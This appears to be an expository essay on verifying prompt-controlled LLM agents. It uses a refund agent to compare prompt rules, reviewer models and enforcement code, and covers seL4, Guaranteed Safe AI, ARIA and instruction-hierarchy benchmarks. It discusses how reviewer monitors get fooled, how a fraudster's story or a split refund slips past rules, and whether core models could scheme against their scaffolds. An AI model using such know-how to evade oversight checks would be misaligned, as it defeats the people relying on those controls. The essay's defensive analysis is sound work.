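# Verifying Prompt-Controlled Language Models: Behavioural Evidence and Formal Guarantees

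## Scaffolds, prompts and the safety claims made for them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers set the network's numerical weights by training it on a large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow requests. Companies that build products on such a model rarely change its weights. They write instructions in ordinary language, put them before whatever the customer types, and run the model inside a larger program that stores records and connects the model to tools such as a search engine or a payment system. The program and its instructions together are called the scaffold, and the trained model inside it is called the core model.

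Many proposals for keeping AI systems safe change the scaffold without changing the network. The developer states a rule in the prompt, has a second model call review the work, and places ordinary code between the model and any consequential action. Verifying such a system means showing that it follows the rule. This is difficult, partly because prompts, model calls and ordinary code are different kinds of components.

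### How a core model turns text into output

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ(j) exp(z(j)/T)

Here *T* is the temperature, a positive number that the developer chooses. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds, and each draw changes the input to every later round.

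Suppose a customer asks a shop for a 240-dollar refund, and the shop's rule sends such requests to a manager. Suppose also that the model has only three possible tokens for the word that decides the outcome. The arithmetic below uses invented scores.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| escalate | 4 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| approve | 1 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
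| ask | 0 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

At a temperature of 1, a thousand identical requests would produce about 47 approvals. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1 and the output becomes repeatable, apart from small numerical differences between runs. But if another phrasing of the request gave "approve" the highest score, a low temperature would make the error nearly certain.

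A system prompt is text that the developer places at the start of the input. The scaffold joins it to the conversation so far, the descriptions of available tools and any outputs from those tools, separates the parts with special markers, and feeds everything to the network as one sequence. Developers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's words, and this works well enough that many products depend on it. However, the network still receives a rule in the system prompt as tokens. The rule shifts the scores for possible next tokens, perhaps by a lot, but the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Sampling programs often discard the least likely tokens, but they select them by probability or rank, so a token that breaks the rule may well remain.

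### What a scaffold contains

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, describes scaffolding as code that developers build around a language model to extend its capabilities. This excludes changes to the network's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The site also defines scaffolding more loosely as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The metaphor comes from construction, and nobody seems to know who first applied it to AI. One early use appears in a paper on PromptChainer, a visual tool for linking prompts so that the output of one call feeds the next.

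Scaffolding spread in 2023 with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs that call a model in a loop to pursue a goal typed in by the user. Seth Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, reported that a non-programmer had made BabyAGI in three days with GPT-4 writing the code, but that a reliably useful agent was much harder to make. Most people who built scaffolds wanted to make models more capable. According to AISafety.info, one simple scaffold can cut error rates by half or more on many types of task. A more specialised one, Voyager, let GPT-4 make diamond pickaxes from scratch in the game Minecraft, which in 2023 was considered very difficult for a system not explicitly trained to do it. A large part of the safety claims' appeal is that they concern a practice that already had commercial reasons to exist.

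For verification, a scaffold has two kinds of parts. A prompt instruction is a rule given to the model as text, which its output may or may not follow. Enforcement code is ordinary software that allows or blocks actions the model proposes. One can tell them apart by imagining that the core model returns the worst possible text. Enforcement code would still give the same protection as before, if it is correctly written and cannot be bypassed, but a prompt instruction would give none.

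### A refund agent with three layers

The shop in the earlier example runs a customer-service agent with one firm rule, which is never to refund more than 200 dollars without a manager's approval. The first layer is a sentence in the system prompt that states the rule. The second is a separate model call that reviews each draft before it takes effect. The third is a code check that runs immediately before the payment tool.

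A customer writes to a shop that a 240-dollar coffee machine arrived broken and that a manager has already agreed to the refund by telephone. The shop has no record of this approval. The scaffold combines the system prompt with the customer's message, and the core model returns a draft reply and a proposed tool call. The tool call is a line in a fixed format that names the payment tool, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because the model's output is only text and affects the world only when other software acts on it.

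The scaffold now makes a fresh model call containing the rule, the draft and a question about whether the draft complies. If the answer is "fail", the program returns the draft for revision or sends the case to a member of staff. If the answer is "pass", the proposed payment goes to the code check, a function that reads the amount from the tool call and looks up the order in a table of approvals that only managers can edit. The function permits the payment if the amount is at most 200 dollars or if an approval for that refund exists, and otherwise refuses it. The story about the telephone call cannot affect this decision because the function never receives the conversation.

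The second layer combines a language model with code. The model reviews under its own prompt instruction, with scores and probabilities like those in the table above, and code carries out the veto when the model's verdict triggers it. Adding a reviewer may be well worth it, but it adds another uncertain step and does not turn the rule into enforcement code.

### The case for scaffolds as a route to safety

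The best-known argument that systems of this type are easier to make safe comes from the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a language model plus files that record its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language, with a program that determines how the model uses those files. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory. The program logs what the inhabitant observes, has the model score the memories for importance, and then has it write a plan for the next day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, began the day intending to run in a local election and spent it canvassing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the terms "beliefs" and "desires" for convenience, and say that none of their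 arguments requires such agents to have real mental states.

They compare these agents with systems that learn from a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that with a language agent, one can simply write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Agents trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys in a setting with far more keys than chests. A language agent that has been told what keys are for should stop when it has enough. Side constraints such as "do not harm humans" can also go into the prompt, as the shop's 200-dollar rule does.

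The other half of their case concerns oversight. If an agent stores its plans as English sentences, people can read them, and a less capable AI system could do much of the reading. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose that a model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and that any plan that fails be stopped automatically. A stricter variant would let the agent act only if, say, ten instances of the model recommended the same plan.

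Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how far language agents would lower the risk of catastrophe, starting from an earlier analysis by Carlsmith. Given human-level general AI, Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at about 10 per cent, the product 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95. These are the probabilities that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems are exposed to inputs that set off power-seeking, that this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control, and that the loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which yields about 0.05 per cent. When they instead reduce the first and third by a half and the second by a quarter, they get 1.9 per cent. The first calculation lowers the risk about two-hundredfold and the second about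 fivefold, and their overall estimate of "approximately one order of magnitude" lies between the two. The reductions are assumptions, not results of experiments with language agents, so the calculations show only what follows if one already accepts that such agents are much easier to direct and monitor.

Herd came to a similar position from cognitive science. He first used the term "language model cognitive architectures" for scaffolds that give a model something like memory and deliberate control of its reasoning, and later preferred "language model agents". His distinctive proposal is the second layer of the refund agent. The scaffold should submit each plan to a new instance of the model that has seen none of the earlier conversation, which Herd compares to bringing a newcomer into a committee. The scaffold prompts this instance to identify how the plan could fail its goals and what its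 worst side effect might be. Further calls estimate how likely each bad outcome is, ordinary code averages the estimates, and the agent revises the plan or turns to a human if the result crosses a threshold. Developers will want to check whether plans work anyway, so also checking whether they are safe takes little extra work.

Part of the argument for a reviewing step is that errors of any kind accumulate over a long task. A chain of five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, succeeds only about 59 per cent of the time. Herd (2025), in *System 2 alignment*, answers that people manage long tasks by noticing their mistakes and trying again, and that a reviewing step gives an agent a way to do the same. As evidence that structured calls can get round a model's blind spots, Herd cites Tree of Thoughts, a method that raised GPT-4's success from 4 to 74 per cent on the "game of 24",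 a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. But simple arithmetic can check an answer to that puzzle, and no such test exists for whether a plan is harmless or a customer's story is true, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would judge those.

### Early doubts

The proponents promised little certainty. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pressed them, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that they "do not claim that language agents offer any guarantees of safety", only that such agents lower the risk. Kirk-Giannini later repeated the claim in the same terms to Yum, a critic who feared that AI systems easier to align would also be easier for malicious people to use. Herd thought internal review alone was too unreliable for an agent that runs without supervision.

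Much of the early debate was about whether the core model could work against the agent built around it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this unlikely. They wrote that the model does not learn from its prompt that its answers drive an agent, and that its weights stay fixed during use, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the memory files, where people could read it. A reader objected that training from human feedback already shapes the weights by scoring whole responses, and that companies would train special versions of their models for agent work. The reply was that this describes a different kind of system. Another critic pointed out that a scheme need not be stored if similar prompts lead the model to devise it again each time.

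The objectors seem to have been right on this point, at least about the systems that people went on to build. The refund agent's own system prompt describes the payment tool, so the model does receive the information that the argument assumes it lacks. Changes in training also support the objectors. Herd describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning on the written reasoning of its o1 and o3 models, first for capability and then, under the name "deliberative alignment", to make them refuse forbidden requests. His earlier case for review assumed an agent without further reinforcement learning, a picture he now calls somewhat out of date. Developers may train the core model to carry out the review instead of scripting it in the scaffold, in which case the scaffold's code would contain no separate reviewer to examine.

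Readability also drew objections. One reader imagined a wrapper around BabyAGI's task list that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it again on the way out. The file would be in perfect English but mean the opposite of what it said. Anyone who inspects the wrapper can undo the reversal, but they would have to inspect it, because the meaning of the sentences in an agent's memory depends on the surrounding program. A model's written reasoning may also fail to reflect the computation behind its answer, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss experimental evidence that this sometimes happens.

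As for the reviewer, Herd listed several of its weaknesses himself. A plan that describes itself as very safe and beneficial may sway the instance that judges it. Developers will also feel pressure to weaken a review that costs too much or vetoes too many plans. Other writers in the same forums worried that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, and that matters a good deal for the refund agent. Let *L* be the event that the core model proposes a refund that breaks the rule, *M* the event that the review passes it, and *F* the event that the code check lets it through. Then

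P(forbidden refund) = P(L) × P(M given L) × P(F given L and M)

Suppose the model lapses on 5 per cent of the requests that require a manager. A reviewer that misses one lapse in ten reduces that to 0.5 per cent before the code check. But if the telephone story that misled the core model also misleads the reviewer, the reviewer might miss six lapses in ten, leaving 3 per cent. The formula depends on the reviewer's accuracy on drafts where the core model has already lapsed, so its average accuracy over all drafts would not show the difference.

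One early reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay asked for a clearer separation between what people had observed of language agents, what they had proved and what they were merely claiming. The same distinction applies to three claims about the refund agent: that the core model follows the instruction, that the review catches its lapses, and that the code blocks any lapses the review misses.

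## What counts as a guarantee

A shop that promises its refund agent will never break the 200-dollar rule might mean either of two very different things. It may have watched the agent for a month and seen no breach, or it may have a mathematical proof about the code that releases the money. People call both of these guarantees. In the strict sense, a guarantee is a proved statement of this form:

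under assumptions A, for every input x in a set X, system S satisfies specification P

It comes with a proof that other people can check. If the system involves chance, the statement may instead limit the probability of failure:

under assumptions A, for every x in X, Pr(S violates P on input x) ≤ ε

Here ε is a fixed small number.

### The parts of a guarantee

The refund agent's code check is the easiest candidate for such a proof. S is a specific version of the function that runs before the payment tool. X contains every possible tool call, paired with every possible state of the approvals table. P is the condition that the function permits a payment only if the amount is at most $200 or the table holds an approval for that refund. A includes the assumptions that only managers can edit the table, that no other route leads to the payment tool, and that the computer executes the function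 correctly.

Each of these parts can go wrong. Suppose the core model responds to the request for 240 dollars by proposing two refunds of 120 dollars. Both pass the check and the theorem is still true, but the customer gets 240 dollars without a manager's approval. The shop meant to limit the total refund on an order, but the rule it wrote limits only each payment. If it had written only that the agent must "handle refunds responsibly", nobody could say whether the two refunds broke the rule.

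A missing assumption is harder to notice. If a developer adds gift-card refunds through a separate service, those refunds bypass the function, so the rule no longer holds even though the proof is still correct. If X is vague, a reader cannot tell whether the proof covers refunds in other currencies. If S is vague, the shop may be relying on a proof about last month's code. And without a proof that others can check, the shop's bank or insurer has to trust the shop's claim.

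A "proved" result counts as a guarantee only if the verification method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false claim proved. A sound tool may still fail to prove a true claim and return "unknown". An unsound tool that is right 99 times in 100 can be very useful for finding bugs, but its "proved" results are only evidence.

### Four grades of claim

Claims about a system's safety fall into four grades. The table gives an example of each for the refund agent.

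| Grade | Claim about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Proof for all cases | Whatever text the core model returns, the code check permits no single payment above 200 dollars without a recorded approval. |
| Proved bound on a probability | Whatever text the core model returns, its chance of guessing the approval code for a given refund is at most 3 in 100 million. |
| Statistical bound with a confidence level | With 95 per cent confidence, the core model proposes a forbidden refund on fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests from the sampled population. |
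| Record of observations | The core model proposed no forbidden refund in 3,000 test conversations. |

The proved bound applies to a slightly different design. The shop's software generates a secret eight-digit code for each refund, a manager approves the refund by releasing the code, and the function allows three attempts to enter it. With 100 million equally likely codes, three different guesses have a 3 in 100 million chance of including the right one. This holds however capable the core model is, provided that the codes are truly random and nothing the model reads reveals them. The probability is easy to calculate because the randomness comes from the shop's own code generator. A similar bound on the core model's behaviour would have to hold for every request a customer might write.

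The statistical bound assumes that requests are drawn at random from one population, so it may no longer hold once a new refund trick spreads among customers. "95 per cent confidence" means that if the shop repeated the exercise many times, at most about one in twenty of the resulting statements would be false. The record of observations is a true account of past conversations. It would remain true even if a developer wrote the 3,000 conversations herself, but the statistical bound would not follow from it.

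Only the first two grades are guarantees in the strict sense, but they are not always more useful. A statistical bound on the whole agent may matter more to the shop than a proof about one function. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that one could also describe a testing method as a guarantee with an assumption attached. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs, rules out certain faults on the assumption that the program in use never reaches a state it did not visit during the tests. That assumption is almost certainly false for any substantial program. Listing an assumption is therefore of little use unless someone also considers how likely it is to hold.

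### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The standard example of a proof about real software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs separate from one another. According to the seL4 project, a machine-checked proof finished in 2009 shows that the kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. For some configurations, further proofs extend this result to the binary code that the processor runs. Other proofs show that one program cannot change another's data, or learn from it, without authorisation.

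*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind seL4's proofs. They assume that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code and some 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices that write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, so a program might still leak information through the timing of its actions. The developers also assume that their proof checker works, but they worry about this much less because its designers kept the part that users have to trust very small.

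The kernel's history fits this division well. In more than fifteen years of testing and use, the seL4 project reports no functional defect in about 10,000 lines of verified code, while its developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. This is the developers' own count, but they also cite independent evidence about CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Researchers who spent about six CPU-years looking for errors in CompCert found none of the middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested.

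In 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team completed a proof that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between programs. They warned that the proof might still hold even if information could leak through extra processor registers that the kernel never read and failed to clear. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on a processor platform for which seL4 already had its proof. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The theorem was still true because the hardware model left out that state, which the kernel never used.

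Murray and van Oorschot argue that this is true of proofs about software in general. A proof concerns a formal model of the system, and no observation can refute it, but people have to examine the machine to find out whether the model matches it. The two authors distinguish three kinds of assumption, all of which apply to the refund agent. The first concerns something the shop controls, which is whether another route leads to the payment tool. The second concerns what a fraudster can do, such as obtain a manager's password, which the shop does not control. The third is that the database returns the approvals that managers stored there, much as the seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works to specification.

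Violating a single assumption can void the whole guarantee. The 2012 theorem applies only if the operator prevents devices from interrupting running programs. An operator who allows interrupts gets no assurance from the theorem as stated, even if they care only about keeping programs' memory separate. A variant that covers this case might be provable. Few outsiders read these conditions. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project's own site explains that the proofs support no such claim. They prefer the more modest account of Gerwin Klein, who wrote that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and lets reviewers focus on the rest.

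### A proof about a chip and a landing on Mars

The Perseverance rover landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021. During the descent, a navigation system compared camera images with stored maps and could steer the craft away from hazards. Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied formal tools to the logic design of one chip in that system, which timed the sensor data and processed the images. Some of the tools checked for places where signals between differently timed parts of the chip could leave it in an unpredictable state. Another, called PropCheck, searched the design's whole range of states for errors. People sometimes cite the landing as a case of formally verified flight software, but the proofs covered less than that.

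Hupcey and Campbell conclude that the design was "bug-free in all legal input scenarios". That claim is too strong, because property checking can only show that a design never violates the properties engineers wrote down. Campbell is a product manager at Siemens EDA, which makes the clock-checking tool they describe. Still, an exhaustive search of a chip's states provides a guarantee that simulation cannot give.

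Engineers relied on tests rather than a proof to judge whether the rover would land safely. NASA's *The Perseverance of Testing* describes how they exposed the hardware to vacuum, vibration and extreme temperatures, and simulated the descent on bright, dark and windy days. They then flew the system on helicopters and, in 2014, twice on a rocket over the Mojave Desert. One engineer credited the rocket flights with showing that the system would work in a fast vertical descent. Unlike the chip, which had a proof for all cases in a stated range, the landing was supported by a record of observations and a good deal of engineering judgement.

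### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

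Without a world model, we can only verify relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, such as "No payment above 200 dollars without a recorded approval." The rule "No customer receives money that the shop does not owe" concerns an outcome, so verifying it would require modelling whether the coffee machine really arrived broken.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. The refund agent's reviewer is at level 2, where a black-box AI system interprets a rule written in natural language. The code check is at level 3, where a person writes a formal specification of a limited property. A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and automated searches for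 failures in the middle. Level 9 includes both a sound bound on the probability of failure and a proof that this probability is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for a person to read.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Their formal definition is looser and also allows an "asymptotic guarantee", in which the estimate of risk would converge on the right answer as computing power increased without limit. This alone implies nothing about the estimate after any particular amount of computing, so it is not a guarantee in the strict sense.

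If the verifier can establish that each output is acceptable, the framework doesn't require anyone to understand how the neural network produced it. The world model can allow for a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting people exactly, but the specification must hold for all of them. A proof about the code check treats the core model the same way, by assuming it could output any text.

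Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the world model. If the proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system should meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. But someone has to estimate ε, because the proof does not provide it, and Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can put trustworthy numbers on assumptions about security without large amounts of data. The guarantee would then be only as reliable as an empirical estimate, and its proponents hoped to improve on such estimates.

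### Objections and replies

Critics of the framework have challenged its premises one at a time. They first point out that proofs apply to symbols and cannot give absolute guarantees about the physical world, a limit the seL4 developers concede. Makers of driverless cars have spent heavily on safety and use formal methods for some components, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Bridges can be used to argue either side. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. But Murray and van Oorschot point out that nobody describes a bridge as "proved" or "formally verified". Engineers use mathematics to estimate how safe it is.

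Critics also object that the worst threats are too complex to model. They argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, it is unclear what to model at all, because a chatbot's developer can't know where a reply will end up.

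Even a perfect theory would need data about initial conditions. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from observation while allowing cautiously for what remains unknown. The critics consider a footnote far too brief a treatment of what is often the hardest part of building a model.

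They also doubt that AI will remove these obstacles in time, since it has helped much more with finding proofs than with building models or collecting data. Finally, a proof about a physical machine is hard for an outsider to use. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser would have to confirm that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. A chatbot user cannot inspect the remote system at all.

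Defenders reply that the critics replaced the actual proposals with harder ones. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other near-term goals, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Neither requires a simulated human body. The defenders' reply seems right for these examples. A machine can check an order against a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof can cover that check, but it would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

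However, the reply doesn't cover everything in the paper. The paper's examples include a medical agent that diagnoses diseases precisely, using a model of the human body as its world model, and a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to humans. The critics' objections apply fully to both.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the objection about complexity. They argue that an AI system that can carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. Even if so, people may not be able to audit a model that an AI system can use, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict where human behaviour is involved. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to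 write the assumptions down, but it does not make them true. Their argument also implies that where no sufficiently accurate model exists, nobody can ensure safety by any method.

A critic with experience of chip design recommended much broader testing in the meantime, because engineers can formally verify only small parts of a chip today, even though chips are far simpler than the world. The reply was that testing gives statistical bounds when use resembles the tests, but that attackers search for odd cases the tests did not include. The refund agent's ordinary customers may resemble last month's, but a fraudster will try requests that last month's customers did not make.

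### The ARIA programme in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and at first directed. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems.

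The plan has since changed considerably. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the 18 million pounds set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical industries. A gatekeeper does little good if people can get the same capabilities without one, and according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

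Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, accepts in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents produce machine-checked proofs about software and hardware, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann cites an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA is providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

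ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and it attributes the new direction to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method. Even so, most of the new targets are the kind that the critics thought attainable. The theoretical work still includes neural networks, with certificates for neural controllers in physical systems. But the original plan was to guarantee what AI systems do in the world, while the proofs now mainly concern the software that AI agents write or check.

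Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Outsiders will also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question. Faster proof search would not have caught the two 120-dollar refunds, because they satisfy the specification the shop wrote.

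## Why prompt instructions and scaffolds resist proof

A proof about the refund agent's code check treats the core model as a source of arbitrary text. The shop would also like to prove that the core model follows the 200-dollar rule and that the reviewer detects when it does not. This is difficult because an instruction has no meaning apart from the network that processes it, the rule is less exact than it looks, and components that work well separately can fail together. A well-known theorem about computer programs does not make such proofs impossible, although it may seem to.

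### An instruction does what the network makes of it

Consider a line of code from the payment function:

if amount > 200 and not approved: refuse()

The programming language's definition determines what this line does for every possible amount. A programmer can work out the result on paper, and any correctly built computer will produce the same result. Computer scientists call this definition the language's semantics, and proofs about software start from it.

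The system prompt contains the sentence "Never refund more than 200 dollars without a manager's approval." English speakers know roughly what it means, but no definition connects the sentence to the core model's output. If *p* is the instruction, *x* is the rest of the input and θ stands for the network's weights, the model's behaviour is a probability distribution over possible outputs *y*:

P_θ(y | p, x)

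This expression necessarily depends on the model's weights. When the shop switches to a newer model, *p* stays the same but the distribution changes, perhaps for the better, so any proof about the old model does not carry over to the new one.

The dependence on the weights matters most when something else in the input conflicts with the rule, as the customer's story about a telephone call does. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how models handle conflicting instructions. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. Their 1,080 scenarios contain up to five incompatible instructions, which come from the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note from an earlier session. In one scenario, each source requires a different capitalisation style for data field names. A reply can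 satisfy only one of these instructions, so ordinary code can be used to check which source the model followed. In one trial of this scenario, a small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the tool result.

The tests covered 14 open-weight models, most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, that range fell to 23 to 63 per cent. When an operator's rule at the start of the input conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model failed to follow the rule in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed it in most cases, at least in the replies where they acted at all.

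In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models given contradictory orders followed the operator's policy less often when it was a system message than when it was a labelled user message with the same text in the same place. The gap appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The refund agent makes payments through tool calls, so a developer who moved the refund rule into the system message to give it more authority would, with these models, have weakened it. By a keyword count, at most 2.9 per cent of replies mentioned the contradiction.

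Proofs about programs also rely on the meaning of a whole program following from the meanings of its parts. Laddha and colleagues tested something similar for prompts by using the results for pairs of conflicting instructions to predict what happens when three or five conflict. In every model, the predictions improved when they accounted for where the line stating the task stood among the instructions, even though that line takes no side in the conflict.

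These models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, and most of the conflicts concerned harmless matters such as file locations. But other studies also find large differences between models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some of the eight models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for the rest it made no difference which channel an instruction came through. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations and found that overall compliance with the higher-ranking instruction ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. On average, models kept to the system prompt in 84.6 per cent of cases where a user's request challenged it, and to the user's request in 69.6 per cent of cases where a tool's output challenged it. Among the system prompt's rules, average compliance was lowest for those about which tools the model may call,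 and the refund rule is close to that type. The three researchers work for a security company, HiddenLayer, and language models did part of the scoring.

Some failures have little to do with whose instruction the model prefers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gave models two competing tasks and compared each response with the exact output required by the system prompt's task. Before extra training, six models matched it in 9.7 to 55.0 per cent of cases. These figures overstate disobedience because an exact match is a strict standard. When a response matched neither task's output, the most common fault in eight of nine models was carrying out a task wrongly rather than choosing the lower-ranking one. A refund agent could likewise follow the shop's instruction over the customer's and still misread the amount.

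*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that adding a sentence saying the system prompt outranks everything else helps little, as shown by the 2025 benchmark IHEval. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told models that lower numbers took priority. Even with only two ranks, no model followed the ranking in at least 95 per cent of its usable replies. McCauley and colleagues found that stronger wording helped some models and not others. The added sentence is itself a prompt instruction, so its effect depends on the model's weights as much as the original rule's does.

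Training is a better remedy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank its sources of instructions, which may explain why the operator did better with that model. The top score of 97.8 per cent suggests that developers can make disobedience uncommon, but a lower failure rate does not give the instruction a formal meaning that a proof could use.

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, offer a more fundamental reply. They argue that because language models are trained rather than programmed, we should study them as biologists study an unfamiliar organism. Prompting then becomes a behavioural science with falsifiable claims, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Unlike a psychologist, an experimenter can return to the same subject in the same state and change one word. Holtzman and Tan cite an early study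 that reported striking new abilities in GPT-4. Later experiments, also conducted entirely through prompts, showed that some of these abilities did not generalise. For example, a model might decode a simple cipher but have trouble encoding a message in it.

This shows that we can learn something about what an instruction does. The conflict experiments are examples of the science that Holtzman and Tan want. But such a science establishes regularities only in the models and situations that someone has tried. The cipher also shows how far those regularities can differ from what we would expect of a person, since someone who can decode a message by shifting its letters can nearly always encode one.

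An instruction has an exact effect on any one model because the model's weights and calculation are fixed. A proof about the instruction would have to be a proof about the weights, and there are billions of them.

### Making the rule exact

Suppose the core model always did precisely what the rule demands. The shop would still have to say what that is.

The broken coffee machine cost 240 dollars. Instead of paying money back, the agent could send a replacement, issue store credit, cancel the card charge before it settles, or take 240 dollars off the customer's next order. Each would cost the shop money much as a refund does, but a rule about payments would cover none of them. If a machine cost 195 dollars and delivery cost 15, the refund would exceed the limit only if delivery counts. A customer with two orders might ask for 150 dollars on each, which would exceed the limit only if the two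 refunds are added together.

"Approval" is at least as ambiguous. It is unclear whether a deputy can approve a refund while the manager is on holiday, or whether approval for 240 dollars covers 255 if the customer then remembers the postage. A manager might also approve every return from a faulty batch in advance, or approve one refund and change their mind an hour later. The hardest case is a manager who says yes because the agent's summary of the complaint was wrong, as the table of approvals would look the same if the summary were right.

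A more careful version of the rule might define T(o, t) as the total value in dollars that the shop has returned on order *o* by time *t*, counting cash, cancelled charges, credit and discounts. The specification would then be:

whenever the shop returns value on order o at time t, either T(o, t) ≤ 200, or a manager issued an approval a for o before t, nobody has revoked a, and T(o, t) ≤ limit(a)

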